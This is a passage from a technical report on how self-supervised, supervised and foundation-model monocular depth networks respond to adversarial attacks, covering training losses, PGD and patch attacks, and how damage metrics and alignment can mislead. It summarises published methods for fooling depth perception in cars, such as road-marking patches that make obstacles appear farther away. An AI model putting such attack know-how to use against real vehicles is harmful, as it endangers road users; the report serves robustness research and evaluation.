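# How self-supervised, supervised and foundation-model depth networks compare under adversarial attack

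## How do the three kinds of depth network learn to judge distance?

Monocular depth estimation predicts how far each point in a single image is from the camera. Engineers want it for self-driving cars, robots and augmented reality because an ordinary camera costs far less than a laser scanner. Neural networks do it well on ordinary images but can fail badly under an adversarial attack, which is a deliberate change to the image. The attacker might add noise too faint to notice or put a printed pattern on the road.

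A self-supervised depth network trains without depth labels, by using the depth it predicts to reconstruct one video frame or stereo view from another. A supervised depth network trains to match measured depth, usually from lidar (a laser scanner) outdoors or a depth camera indoors. A depth foundation model, such as MiDaS or Depth Anything, is a large network trained on many mixed datasets to work on any kind of image. Nearly all networks of all three kinds have an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into a depth map. If one kind is easier to attack than another, the cause could be the training signal, the encoder or the data, because networks of different kinds usually differ in more than one of these.

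### Why one image is not enough

A pixel records the colour of light from one direction but not how far the light has travelled, so a small car nearby and a large car far away can fill the same pixels. Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, call estimating depth from a single image ill-posed because one image fits many plausible depth maps. A second viewpoint would make it possible to triangulate the distance. Without one, a network can only use regularities in its training images.

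Some of these regularities are rather crude. Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, turned street images upside down and fed them to a network trained on KITTI, a dataset of images and lidar scans from a car driving around Karlsruhe. The network still predicted that the bottom half of the picture, now sky, was near and that the top half, now road and cars, was far. VNL, a supervised network trained on indoor rooms, had less of this bias. The bias therefore probably comes from training on street scenes, where the road is always at the bottom, although VNL was also trained with a different signal.

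Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Road Markings*, looked for the cues more directly by computing how strongly eight networks' predicted depth for an object responds to each pixel of the image. The most influential pixels were often on the road near the object. Their explanation is that a road provides a ruler for whatever stands on it, because it runs towards a vanishing point and its real width stays the same. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, had already suspected that single-image depth estimation is inherently vulnerable because it depends too much on non-depth cues.

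### Training on video or stereo pairs

The self-supervised network that Godard and colleagues built, Monodepth2, shows how a network can learn depth with no depth labels at all. Take a target frame from a video and a source frame from a moment earlier or later. The depth network receives the target frame alone and outputs a depth for every pixel. A second network, the pose network, receives both frames and outputs the camera's motion between them. Depth and motion together determine where each target pixel $p_t$ should appear in the source frame. Chawla, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers in Unsupervised Structure-from-Motion*, write that position as

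$$p_s \sim K R\, D_t(p_t)\, K^{-1} p_t + K T$$

Here $K$ is a matrix holding the camera's focal lengths and image centre, $D_t(p_t)$ is the predicted depth, and $R$ and $T$ are the rotation and translation from the target camera to the source camera. $K^{-1}p_t$ gives the ray through the pixel, and the depth determines the point on that ray. $R$ and $T$ convert the point to the source camera's coordinates, and $K$ projects it onto the source image. The sign $\sim$ means equal up to a common factor, which the projection divides out.

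Reading off the source frame's colour at $p_s$ for every target pixel gives a reconstruction of the target frame. If depth and motion are right, the reconstruction should match the real frame. The photometric loss measures the mismatch:

$$pe(I_a, I_b) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(I_a, I_b)\bigr) + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert I_a - I_b\rVert_1, \qquad \alpha = 0.85$$

The second term, L1, is the absolute difference in colour. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small neighbourhoods instead of single pixels. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the mismatch, and the pose network is not used afterwards.

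Occlusion spoils this scheme in places. A pixel beside a parked car may be visible in the previous frame and hidden in the next, and then even a perfect depth reconstructs it wrongly from the next frame. Earlier methods averaged the error over the source frames, which could blur depth at object edges. Monodepth2 takes the smaller error at each pixel:

$$L_p = \min_{t'}\, pe(I_t, I_{t' \to t})$$

where $I_{t' \to t}$ is the reconstruction from source frame $t'$. Moving objects cause a different failure. A car that keeps pace with the camera barely changes from frame to frame, just as something extremely far away would, and video-trained networks tend to predict a hole of infinite depth where it stands. Godard and colleagues therefore leave out of the loss any pixel that matches the source frame better before the warping than after it. They also add a small smoothness term, because a great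 many wrong depths can reconstruct an image correctly, especially on surfaces without texture.

Video leaves the overall scale unknown. Multiplying every depth and the translation $T$ by the same number scales the whole right-hand side of the formula by that number but leaves the pixel $p_s$ where it was, so the reconstruction and the loss don't change. With a stereo pair, the distance between the two cameras is known in advance, which fixes $T$ and therefore the size of the scene. Wong and colleagues chose the stereo version of Monodepth2 because they wanted to make whole scenes appear 5% or 10% nearer, which needs an output in metric scale.

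Monodepth2 is small by current standards. Its encoder is ResNet18, a convolutional network with 11 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset. Training on video took 12 hours on one graphics card. The last layer outputs a number $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, which the formula $D = 1/(a\sigma + b)$ converts to a depth between 0.1 and 100 units. The raw output therefore behaves like disparity, which is proportional to inverse depth, so near objects have large values.

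### Training on measured depth

A supervised network learns by comparing its output with measured depth, so it doesn't need a second view. But it is hard to collect enough measurements. *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tests its attacks on KITTI depth data, which has 85,898 training images. KITTI's makers merged lidar scans from consecutive frames to fill gaps, but only about 30% of pixels have a depth value, and the loss can't be computed at the rest. Indoors, depth cameras give denser maps over a shorter range, and NYUv2 is the standard dataset of this kind.

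One well-known loss for such labels comes from David Eigen and colleagues. Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*, write it as

$$L_{\mathrm{silog}} = \min_s \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(\log(e^{s} z_i) - \log z_i^{*}\bigr)^2$$

where $z_i$ is the predicted depth, $z_i^{*}$ the measured one, and $M$ the number of pixels with a valid label. The logarithm makes the error relative: predicting 20 metres for an object at 10 costs as much as predicting 80 for one at 40. The free number $s$ absorbs any error common to the whole image. The best $s$ cancels the average log error, and what remains is half the variance of the log errors. A prediction that doubles every distance in the scene therefore has a loss of zero. In this pure form the loss teaches proportions only, and a network that should output metres needs a loss that also rises when the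 overall scale is wrong.

Self-supervised and supervised networks have usually trained on a single dataset, and both do poorly on others. Ranftl and colleagues measured the share of pixels whose depth was wrong by more than a factor of 1.25, after correcting each prediction's scale and shift. For Monodepth2, trained on KITTI's video of German streets, the share was 5.5% on KITTI and 33.3% on NYUv2. For a supervised network by Fu and colleagues, trained on KITTI's lidar labels, it was 7.1% on KITTI and 40.6% on NYUv2.

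### Training on many datasets at once

Pooling datasets is the natural remedy, but their labels come in incompatible forms. Lidar and depth cameras give metres. Structure-from-motion, which reconstructs a place from many photographs, gives depth up to an unknown scale. Stereo films and stereo videos from the web give disparity with both scale and shift unknown, since nobody recorded the geometry of the cameras. MiDaS, the network that Ranftl and colleagues trained in 2019, predicts disparity and uses a loss that ignores scale and shift alike. Before the comparison, the prediction and the label each go through the same normalisation:

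$$t(d) = \mathrm{median}(d), \qquad s(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} |d_i - t(d)|, \qquad \hat d = \frac{d - t(d)}{s(d)}$$

The loss then sums the absolute differences $|\hat d_i - \hat d_i^{*}|$, leaving out the largest 20% in each image on the grounds that outliers in imperfect labels should never influence training. Another term compares gradients at four resolutions to keep depth edges sharp and in the right place.

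This gives an affine-invariant output, which is correct only up to an unknown scale and shift. Without the shift, even the ratio of two distances is unknown. For example, if two pixels have disparities of 0.2 and 0.4, the second is half as far away as the first. Adding 0.2 to both disparities leaves the loss unchanged, but the second pixel is then two-thirds as far away as the first.

MiDaS trained on five sources: 3,600 curated stereo images from the web (ReDWeb), 130,000 images with structure-from-motion depth (MegaDepth), 220,000 indoor depth-camera images (DIML Indoor), 75,000 frames from 3D films, and a collection of web stereo videos listed at 1.5 million frames (WSVD). KITTI and NYUv2 served only as test sets. The encoder was ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network, pretrained on a massive weakly labelled image collection and then on ImageNet. Pretraining was thus already part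 of the method in 2019, and in a separate comparison a better encoder alone improved results by up to 15%. By the error count above, MiDaS got 23.9% of pixels wrong on KITTI and 9.6% on NYUv2. It did far worse than Monodepth2 on KITTI, the dataset Monodepth2 was trained on, and far better indoors.

*Depth Anything* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the affine-invariant loss but trains on more images. Because labelled images are scarce and unlabelled ones are easy to collect, it uses one network to label images for another. The teacher network trains on 1.5 million labelled images from six datasets, with labels from stereo matching or structure-from-motion. The training data again excludes KITTI and NYUv2 so that they can serve as unseen tests. The trained teacher then predicts disparity for about 62 million unlabelled images from eight public collections, including 13.1 million from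 ImageNet-21K, 11.1 million from SA-1B and 8.2 million driving images from BDD100K. A student network starts afresh and trains on both sets, with two of these pseudo-labelled images for every labelled one.

Adding the 62 million images did not improve results at first. Teacher and student shared an architecture and a pretrained encoder, and Yang and colleagues suspect that they made the same mistakes. Results improved once the student had a harder task. The teacher labels the clean image, while the student has to reproduce that label from a version with distorted colours and blur, and half the time from a composite in which a rectangle of one image replaces part of another. These distortions are random rather than computed to fool the network, so the procedure is not adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked images to learn to resist attack.

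The teacher's and student's encoders both start from DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on unlabeled images. During training, an extra loss term keeps the student's features close to those of a frozen copy of DINOv2. DINOv2 produces similar features for the front and rear of a car even though their depths differ, so the term switches off at any pixel where the student's features are already similar enough to the frozen copy's.

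The training recipe changed with *Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, November 2025). Its teacher trains only on synthetic images, where depth is exact and complete. The paper lists twenty datasets for the teacher and describes the synthetic data behind version 2 as relatively limited. The single-image student trains only on otherwise unlabelled images that the teacher has labelled. The main network accepts any number of views and trains on real scans and reconstructions as well as synthetic scenes. It switches to the teacher's labels after 120,000 of its 200,000 training steps.

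Versions 1 and 2 predict disparity, while version 3 predicts depth, in both cases up to scale and shift. An attack that raises the output value for a car therefore makes the car appear nearer in version 2 but farther away in version 3, which could confuse an attacker or anyone comparing attacks.

### Where the labels overlap

"Supervised" and "self-supervised" describe a training signal, and "foundation model" describes mainly the amount and variety of data. Architecture is a separate choice. One option is DPT (dense prediction transformer), which Ranftl, Bochkovskiy and Koltun (2021) designed in *Vision Transformers for Dense Prediction* to replace the convolutional encoder. A convolution combines neighbouring pixels, so a convolutional network gathers wider context only gradually, by stacking layers and shrinking the image. DPT cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each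 into a vector, called a token. Self-attention then lets every token influence every other in every layer. DPT-Base has 12 of these layers and DPT-Large has 24, while DPT-Hybrid puts 12 on top of a convolutional ResNet-50. All three use a convolutional decoder.

Versions of DPT exist for all three training signals. Its inventors trained it with the MiDaS loss on an enlarged mix of datasets, which makes it a foundation model, and then fine-tuned it on KITTI and on NYUv2, which makes it a supervised network. They report about 1.4 million images in the enlarged mix, but the five MiDaS sources alone add up to more than that as listed in 2019, presumably because the two counts treat video frames differently. Chawla and colleagues modified the DPT decoder, joined it to a transformer encoder and trained the resulting network on KITTI video with Monodepth2's losses. Its average relative error on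 unattacked images was 0.112, compared with 0.111 for the convolutional version.

A depth network is called self-supervised here if it trains without depth labels, regardless of how its encoder was pretrained. Monodepth2 is self-supervised, although its encoder starts from weights trained for ImageNet classification. Depth Anything has an encoder pretrained without labels, but it is not self-supervised in this sense because its decoder learns from depth labels and pseudo-labels.

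The table lists the networks that the attack studies in this report use most often. For Depth Hints, ManyDepth, AdaBins and GLPN, the encoder column follows Liu and colleagues' division of their eight target networks into convolutional and transformer-based ones.

| Network | Training signal | Encoder | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | self-supervised: video, stereo pairs or both | ResNet18, convolutional | KITTI | disparity, converted to depth; metric only with stereo |
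| Depth Hints | self-supervised, helped by classical stereo matching | convolutional | KITTI | depth |
| ManyDepth | self-supervised; uses several frames | convolutional | KITTI | depth up to scale |
| VNL | supervised | convolutional | NYUv2 in the attack by Wong and colleagues | depth in metres |
| AdaBins | supervised | in the transformer group | KITTI | depth |
| GLPN | supervised | in the transformer group | KITTI | depth |
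| MiDaS (2019) | depth labels from mixed datasets | ResNeXt-101, convolutional | five datasets | affine-invariant disparity |
| DPT (2021) | as MiDaS; also fine-tuned on measured depth | vision transformer, or hybrid with ResNet-50 | about 1.4 million images; KITTI or NYUv2 for fine-tuning | affine-invariant disparity; depth after fine-tuning |
| Depth Anything (2024) | depth labels and pseudo-labels | DINOv2 vision transformer | 1.5 million labelled and 62 million unlabelled images | affine-invariant disparity |

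Network names in attack studies can be ambiguous. Liu and colleagues group the MiDaS they attacked with the transformers, so it must be a later version than the convolutional network of 2019. They cite the DINOv2 paper for "DPT", which suggests a DINOv2 encoder with a DPT decoder but leaves the exact weights unclear. They also describe the output of all eight networks as relative depth, which is at best a simplification because the original MiDaS and Depth Anything predict disparity.

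### How an attack works

The photometric loss, the lidar scans and the teacher are used only during training. Once trained, every network in the table takes an image and returns a depth map (ManyDepth also takes earlier frames), so an attacker can treat them all in much the same way.

The usual attack changes all pixels a little. A perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, sets the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Wong and colleagues used budgets from 0.002 to 0.02. Their pixel values must run from 0 to 1, because changes that small would be rounded away on a scale of 0 to 255. Their largest budget equals about 5 steps out of 255, and they describe the result as visually imperceptible.

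To spend the budget well, the attacker uses the gradient, the same tool that trains the network. Training holds the image fixed and changes the weights to reduce a loss. The attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image to increase one. The simplest method, FGSM (fast gradient sign method), moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

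$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\bigl\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f(x_k), y)\bigr)\bigr\}$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x_k$ the attacked image after $k$ steps, $f$ the network, $y$ the reference depth and $\alpha$ the step size (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the photometric loss). If a pixel's change exceeds the budget, clipping reduces it to the maximum allowed. Zhang and colleagues use this rule and call it iterative FGSM. PGD commonly differs only in starting from a random point within the budget.

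An untargeted attack, as in the formula, makes the depth map as wrong as possible. A targeted attack moves the prediction towards a wrong answer chosen beforehand, so the plus sign in the formula becomes a minus. Zhang and colleagues set the target to 100 metres inside the outline of a car, cyclist or pedestrian and to the true depth everywhere else. Wong and colleagues made their targets by rescaling the network's own prediction, flipping it or removing a car from it, so the attacker needs no measured depth. Their optimisation ran for 500 steps, or about 12 seconds per image.

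Attack methods carried over from classification can go wrong when applied to depth. When a classifier's confidence in the old label falls, its confidence in some other label has to rise, so pushing away from the old answer and pulling towards the new one work together. Depth predictions aren't linked in this way. Wong and colleagues found that an attack that did both overshot the target depth, and they kept only the part that pulls predictions towards the target.

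A network's output type limits which attack targets make sense. Making everything appear 10% nearer is an error for a network that outputs metres, but not for one with affine-invariant output, because its training loss doesn't penalise uniform rescaling.

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal attack looks for one perturbation that works on many images, which is harder to find but requires no further computation during the attack. In both cases the attacker needs access to the digital image, because adding faint noise to an entire physical scene is impractical.

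Patch attacks avoid that difficulty. They change only one region of the image, by any amount, so the attacker can print the pattern and put it in front of the camera. The patches in *Monocular Depth Estimators* (2020) measured between 50 by 50 and 100 by 100 pixels, or roughly 0.5% to 2% of a KITTI image. The patch is randomly rotated and scaled during optimisation so that it will still work when the camera sees it at a different size or angle. Yamanaka and colleagues also modelled perspective, and aimed to cause depth errors only around the patch. Liu and colleagues instead aimed to increase the predicted depth of whatever stands just beyond the patch, which they disguised as a road marking a lane wide and about 4.5 metres long. The patch does not touch the obstacle, but exploits the dependence on the road that they had found in all eight networks.

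The update rule uses the gradient of the target network itself, and an attack with that access is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot look inside the target. The attacker can instead send it many images and study its outputs, or use a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on a surrogate network that the attacker does have and then tries it on the target. The differences between the networks matter when choosing a surrogate, which may share the target's training signal, its encoder, its data or none of these. Liu and colleagues assume white-box access, arguing that an attacker could rent a car of the same model as the victim's and reverse-engineer the network inside.

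## How can attacks be compared across networks whose outputs differ?

To compare how fragile two depth networks are, researchers need a measure of damage that means the same thing for both. Attack studies use several measures, which can give conflicting results for the same attack. Choosing a measure is hardest when one network outputs metres and the other outputs disparity with an unknown scale and shift.

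### Ways to measure the damage

Root mean squared error, or RMSE, is a common way to compare a prediction with lidar:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|Y^*|}\sum_{y^*\in Y^*}(y^*-y)^2}$$

Here $y^*$ is a measured depth, $y$ is the prediction at the same pixel, and $Y^*$ is the set of all measurements. Zhang and colleagues used RMSE for untargeted attacks. RMSE leaves out damage at pixels without a lidar value, which are most of the pixels in KITTI. Squaring also gives large errors extra weight. An error of 40 metres at only one pixel in 100 gives the same RMSE, 4 metres, as an error of 4 metres at all 100. RMSE also includes errors the network already made on the clean image. Zhang and colleagues report increases of up to tenfold, but this ratio depends partly on clean accuracy. An attacked RMSE of 30 metres is a tenfold increase for a network that started at 3 metres but a fivefold increase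 for one that started at 6.

For targeted attacks, Wong and colleagues measured the absolute relative error against the depth that the attacker wanted, $d^t$:

$$\mathrm{ARE} = \frac{|f(x+v)-d^t|}{d^t}$$

where $v$ is the perturbation. A low value means that the attack succeeded, which is the opposite of RMSE. The value also needs a starting point for comparison. If the target is the same scene 10% nearer, an attack that does nothing already has an error of 0.1/0.9, or 11%. Wong and colleagues got within about 3% of such targets with a budget of 0.002 (pixel scale 0 to 1), so their attack covered about 70% of the way. They also tried to turn the predicted scene upside down and ended about 15% from the target with a budget of 0.02. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how far the original prediction was from the flipped one.

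Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, used the mean depth error in metres over one object:

$$E_d = \frac{\sum |D(x)-D(\hat x)|\odot M_o}{\sum M_o}$$

$D(x)$ and $D(\hat x)$ are the predictions before and after the attack, and the mask $M_o$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Comparing the two predictions needs no lidar and isolates the effect of the attack. But the score is the same whether the attack makes a car appear 5 metres farther away or 5 metres nearer, and it doesn't penalise a network that misplaced the car before the attack. An error of 6 metres is also very large for a car at 7 metres, the distance in the main test, but modest for one at 35 metres. For ManyDepth, whose depth is correct only up to scale, the error in metres also depends on the factor used to convert its output to metres.

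The mean relative shift ratio of Liu and colleagues divides the change by the clean prediction, so the unknown scale cancels:

$$\xi_r = \frac{\sum \bigl(D(\hat x)-D(x)\bigr)\odot M_o}{\sum D(x)\odot M_o}$$

A positive value means the object appears farther away. The changes keep their signs, so the ratio can be zero if half of a car appears farther away and the other half appears nearer.

The affected-region ratio is the share of an object's pixels whose depth changes by more than some threshold. It measures how widely the damage spreads, but not how far the changes exceed the threshold. The threshold also varies between studies. Cheng and colleagues require a change of at least 10 metres, while Liu and colleagues require an increase of more than 14%. A car 7 metres away would therefore have to appear at least 17 metres away to count under the first definition, but only about 8 metres away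 under the second. Liu and colleagues justify their threshold as an error of at least 2.7 metres at a distance of 12 metres, but 14% of 12 metres is only 1.7 metres. This discrepancy probably matters little, because raising the threshold to 50% in their test lowered the ratio only from 0.976 to 0.887.

A hypothetical car 10 metres away shows how far the measures can diverge. The network puts every pixel of the car at 11 metres before the attack and at 15 metres afterwards, and the attacker's target was 22 metres.

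| Measure, on the car only | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE against lidar | 15 − 10 | 5 m |
| Absolute relative error against the target | (22 − 15) / 22 | 32% |
| Mean depth error | 15 − 11 | 4 m |
| Mean relative shift ratio | (15 − 11) / 11 | 0.36 |
| Affected-region ratio, 10-metre threshold | 4 is below 10 | 0 |
| Affected-region ratio, 14% threshold | 15/11 is above 1.14 | 1 |

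The same attack affects either none of the car or all of it, depending on the threshold.

### When scale and shift are unknown

Dividing by the clean prediction removes an unknown scale but not an unknown shift. Suppose a network outputs $q$, and the inverse depth is $sq+t$ with $s = 0.2$ per metre. If an attack lowers $q$ from 0.5 to 0.4, the effect on predicted distance depends on $t$. If $t = 0$, the inverse depth falls from 0.10 to 0.08 per metre, so the predicted distance rises from 10 metres to 12.5, an increase of 25%. If $t = -0.04$ per metre, the inverse depth falls from 0.06 to 0.04 per metre, so the predicted distance rises from 16.7 metres to 25, an increase of 50%.

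Writing $z$ and $z'$ for the depth before and after the attack, and $q'$ for the attacked output, shows why:

$$\frac{z'}{z} = \frac{sq+t}{sq'+t} = \frac{q+t/s}{q'+t/s}$$

The relative change in depth depends on $t/s$, the ratio of shift to scale, which can't be determined from an affine-invariant network's output. Liu and colleagues report an average ratio of 1.507 over eight networks, which they translate into an obstacle at 12 metres appearing to be at 30 metres. For networks with an unknown shift, this conversion is valid only if the shift happens to be zero.

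Applying the ratio directly to disparity causes another problem. In the example, $q$ falls by 20% whatever the shift is. Disparity can't fall by more than 100%, while depth can increase without limit, so it makes little sense to average disparity ratios with depth ratios across networks.

A strong attack can push the converted disparity to zero or below. With $t = -0.04$, the disparity is zero and the depth infinite when $q$ reaches 0.2. Benchmarks avoid such values by imposing a minimum disparity. *DepthMaster* (2026) uses the inverse of the largest valid depth, and *OpenDepth* (2026) uses a constant $\epsilon$ (not the perturbation budget). The reported error of a successful attack may then depend on the chosen minimum.

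### How alignment can erase an attack

Benchmarks usually deal with unknown scale by aligning each prediction with the measured depth before computing the error. For self-supervised networks, the usual method is median scaling, which multiplies the whole prediction by

$$s^* = \frac{\mathrm{median}(z^*)}{\mathrm{median}(z)}$$

where $z^*$ is the measured depth. Now suppose an attack makes everything appear 30% farther away. The median prediction rises by 30%, $s^*$ falls to compensate, and the aligned depth map is identical to the one before the attack. Wong and colleagues found that a budget of 0.02 was enough to rescale Monodepth2's scenes by up to 30% with little error. After median scaling, a perfect attack of this kind would appear to have done nothing.

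Least-squares alignment can erase even more. *OpenDepth* fits a scale $a$ and a shift $b$ to the raw output $p_i$ by solving

$$(a^*, b^*) = \arg\min_{a,b}\sum_i \left(ap_i+b-\frac{1}{d_i}\right)^2$$

where $d_i$ is the measured depth. Consider objects at 10, 20 and 40 metres, and an attack that halves each inverse depth and then adds 0.01 per metre. The objects now appear at 16.7, 28.6 and 44.4 metres. The nearest has moved by two-thirds of its distance and the farthest by only a ninth, so this is not a uniform rescaling. But doubling the inverse depths and subtracting 0.02 restores all three exactly, and the fit will find those numbers.

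A vehicle can't make this correction because it requires the measured depths, and a vehicle that had them would have little need for the network. Liu and colleagues take 12 metres as the stopping distance at 50 km/h. If the whole scene appears 30% farther away, an obstacle at 12 metres appears to be at 15.6 metres, and the vehicle may brake too late even if the aligned error is zero. The correction is more reasonable for uses such as blurring the background of a photograph, where only relative depth matters.

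Alignment can hide large depth errors even without an attack. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, tested 11 recent networks that output metres on 4,406 everyday images. They ran some networks both with and without the camera's true focal length and other internal parameters, for a total of 18 evaluations. An image counted as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had predicted depths within a factor of 1.25 of the measured depth. Failure rates ranged from 7.7% to 44.0% without alignment, but fell to between 0.0% and 0.4% after the best scale correction for each image, except for one network at 2.7%.

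Studies still commonly align the outputs of all networks before comparing them. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) fits scale and shift even for networks that output metres, to compare them fairly with networks that don't. This is a fair test of relative depth, but an attack study that used the same method could not detect attacks on scale.

Alignment can be unreliable when an attack changes only part of the image. *BenchDepth* (2025) disturbs part of a perfect depth map and computes the usual accuracy measures with and without alignment. With alignment, the outliers distort the fit, and the accuracy no longer reflects the quality of the map. A patch attack is also a local disturbance, so the fit may shift to accommodate the patch and make undamaged parts of the road look wrong. Median scaling is less sensitive to this because changing a small part of the image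 barely moves the median.

A simple remedy is to fit the scale and shift once, on the clean prediction, and apply the same values to the attacked prediction. The effect of a global attack then remains visible, and a patch cannot distort the fit. If a study aligns every image separately anyway, it should at least report the scale factors, as Jiang and colleagues recommend for ordinary benchmarks. For example, if the factor falls from 1.00 to 0.77 under attack, the predicted scene has grown by 30%.

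### What else has to be equal

Even a good measure can't make results comparable if the attacks differ in strength, and attack settings vary widely between studies. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) attacks a depth network with a DINOv2 encoder, using far fewer steps than Wong and colleagues but a larger perturbation budget. Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, perturb only the pixels of one object.

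| Study | Pixels changed | Budget (pixel scale 0 to 1) | Steps | Aim of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | all | 0.002 to 0.02 | 500 | reach a chosen depth map |
| *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* | all | 0.031 | 10 | increase the error against measured depth |
| Cheng and colleagues (2024) | one object | 0.05 to 0.2 | 10 | make the object appear farther away |
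| Liu and colleagues | a patch on the road | unlimited | 500 or 1,000 | make the obstacle appear farther away |

The error an attack produces can depend heavily on the loss it uses. Cheng and colleagues (2022) attacked Monodepth2 using two losses, with the patch in the same place on the same car. The mean error was 8.47 metres when the loss covered only the patch's area and 14.95 metres when it covered the whole car. An attacker can also raise the photometric loss, but this does not necessarily maximise the depth error.

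The number and size of the steps determine how much of the budget the attacker can use. Cheng and colleagues (2024) took 10 steps of a quarter of the budget each, enough to reach the edge of the budget from any starting point. Liu and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps against MiDaS and DPT but 500 against the other six networks, and they also varied the weight on the patch's camouflage. They may have done this to get the best result against each network, but it makes the networks harder to compare. Gradient steps can also settle on a weak perturbation when a much stronger one exists within the budget. Restarting the attack from several random points and keeping the most damaging result reduces that risk.

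An attacker controls more values in a higher-resolution image. Wong and colleagues used images of 640 by 192 pixels, while Cheng and colleagues (2024) used 1024 by 320, which gives the attacker 2.7 times as many pixels to change under the same budget per pixel.

A patch's size relative to the object matters more than its size in pixels, since the object looks smaller from farther away. Cheng and colleagues (2022) mostly used patches covering one ninth of a car's rear, and larger patches were more effective against all three networks they tested. Position also matters, as the error for Monodepth2 ranged from 3.23 to 14.95 metres depending on which ninth the patch covered. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) reports an average error of 18 metres with a patch of the same relative size but a different attack.

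The networks being compared need similar accuracy on clean images, because a useless network can be perfectly robust. A network that predicts 10 metres for every pixel of every image would have a mean depth error of zero under any attack, if the error is measured against its own clean prediction. In a milder case, reported by Cheng and colleagues in 2024, one form of adversarial training reduced Monodepth2's error under an attack on a tenth of the pixels from 6.08 to 1.75 metres, but its ordinary error on KITTI rose from 2.13 to 3.22.

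Training data is the hardest condition to hold fixed. If only one of two networks trained on KITTI, a test on KITTI images reflects familiarity with the dataset as well as the training signal. Isolating the training signal would require training the same encoder and decoder on the same images, once with the photometric loss and once with lidar. Repeating each training run would also show how much the results vary by chance. Liu and colleagues give no error bars for their results on 100 street scenes, so small differences between their networks may be due to chance.

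### Weak attacks and unhelpful gradients

An attack gives only a lower limit on the possible damage. When it fails, the network may be robust, or the attacker may have searched badly.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) attacked Monodepth2 and Depth Hints with patches covering a ninth of a car's rear, and used two methods to choose where the patch goes. An older search method, which moves a patch of fixed size step by step in whichever direction most helps the attack, caused an error of 13.90 metres for Monodepth2 and 2.51 for Depth Hints. Depth Hints therefore looked more than five times as robust. Their own method starts with a patch over the whole car and uses gradients to move its edges inwards. It caused errors of 16.84 and 15.23 metres, so almost all of the apparent robustness of Depth Hints came from the weaker search.

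Comparing networks at only one budget can be just as misleading, so a curve of error against budget is much more informative. When Cheng and colleagues (2024) attacked the same two networks by PGD with a budget of 0.1, the error was 11.68 metres for Monodepth2 and 6.44 metres for Depth Hints. With a budget of 0.2, the order reversed, with errors of 17.10 metres for Monodepth2 and 18.37 metres for Depth Hints.

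They also tried Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. With a budget of 0.1 and 5,000 queries, it caused an error of 0.92 metres for Monodepth2, while Auto-PGD, a gradient attack, caused 10.2 metres with the same budget. Testing with Square Attack alone could therefore have made Monodepth2 seem robust.

A gradient describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the current image. It is a poor guide to larger changes if that response is almost flat, or if it rises and falls many times within the budget. If the system rounds pixel values before the network receives them, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. In all these cases a damaging perturbation may still exist, but PGD will have difficulty finding it.

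One warning sign that a white-box attack is flawed is that a query or transfer attack does more damage with the same budget. This did not happen on Monodepth2, where the white-box Auto-PGD did 11 times as much damage as the query-based Square Attack. Another warning sign is an error that keeps growing as the attacker adds steps or restarts, which means that the search had not finished. A third check is to use a very large budget. At 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, which removes all the information a network needs to estimate depth. If the measured error is still small, something is wrong with the attack.

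## Does learning from video instead of lidar make a network easier to attack?

Early attacks badly damaged the depth estimates of both self-supervised and supervised networks, and none of the experiments below shows that either training signal by itself makes a network more fragile. Researchers have hardly tested the plausible arguments on either side. The best-controlled comparison changes the training signal while keeping the network the same, but only when hardening the network against attack, after it had already learned from video and stereo pairs.

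### Why the training signal might matter

One argument against the photometric loss concerns blank surfaces. With a stereo pair, a target pixel at horizontal position $u$ and predicted depth $D$ takes its colour from position $u - fb/D$ in the other image, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $b$ is the distance between the cameras. If $D$ changes slightly, the colour changes at the rate

$$|I_s'|\,\frac{fb}{D^2}$$

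where $I_s'$ is the change in colour per pixel along the row. On a white wall $I_s'$ is zero, so a whole range of depths gives the same loss, and training gives the network no reason to prefer the right one. Distance weakens the signal too. With KITTI's camera spacing of 0.54 metres and a focal length of 720 pixels, predicting a depth one metre too large shifts the matching point by about 3.5 pixels for an object at 10 metres, but by only 0.15 pixels at 50 metres. A lidar measurement would expose the error in all these cases.

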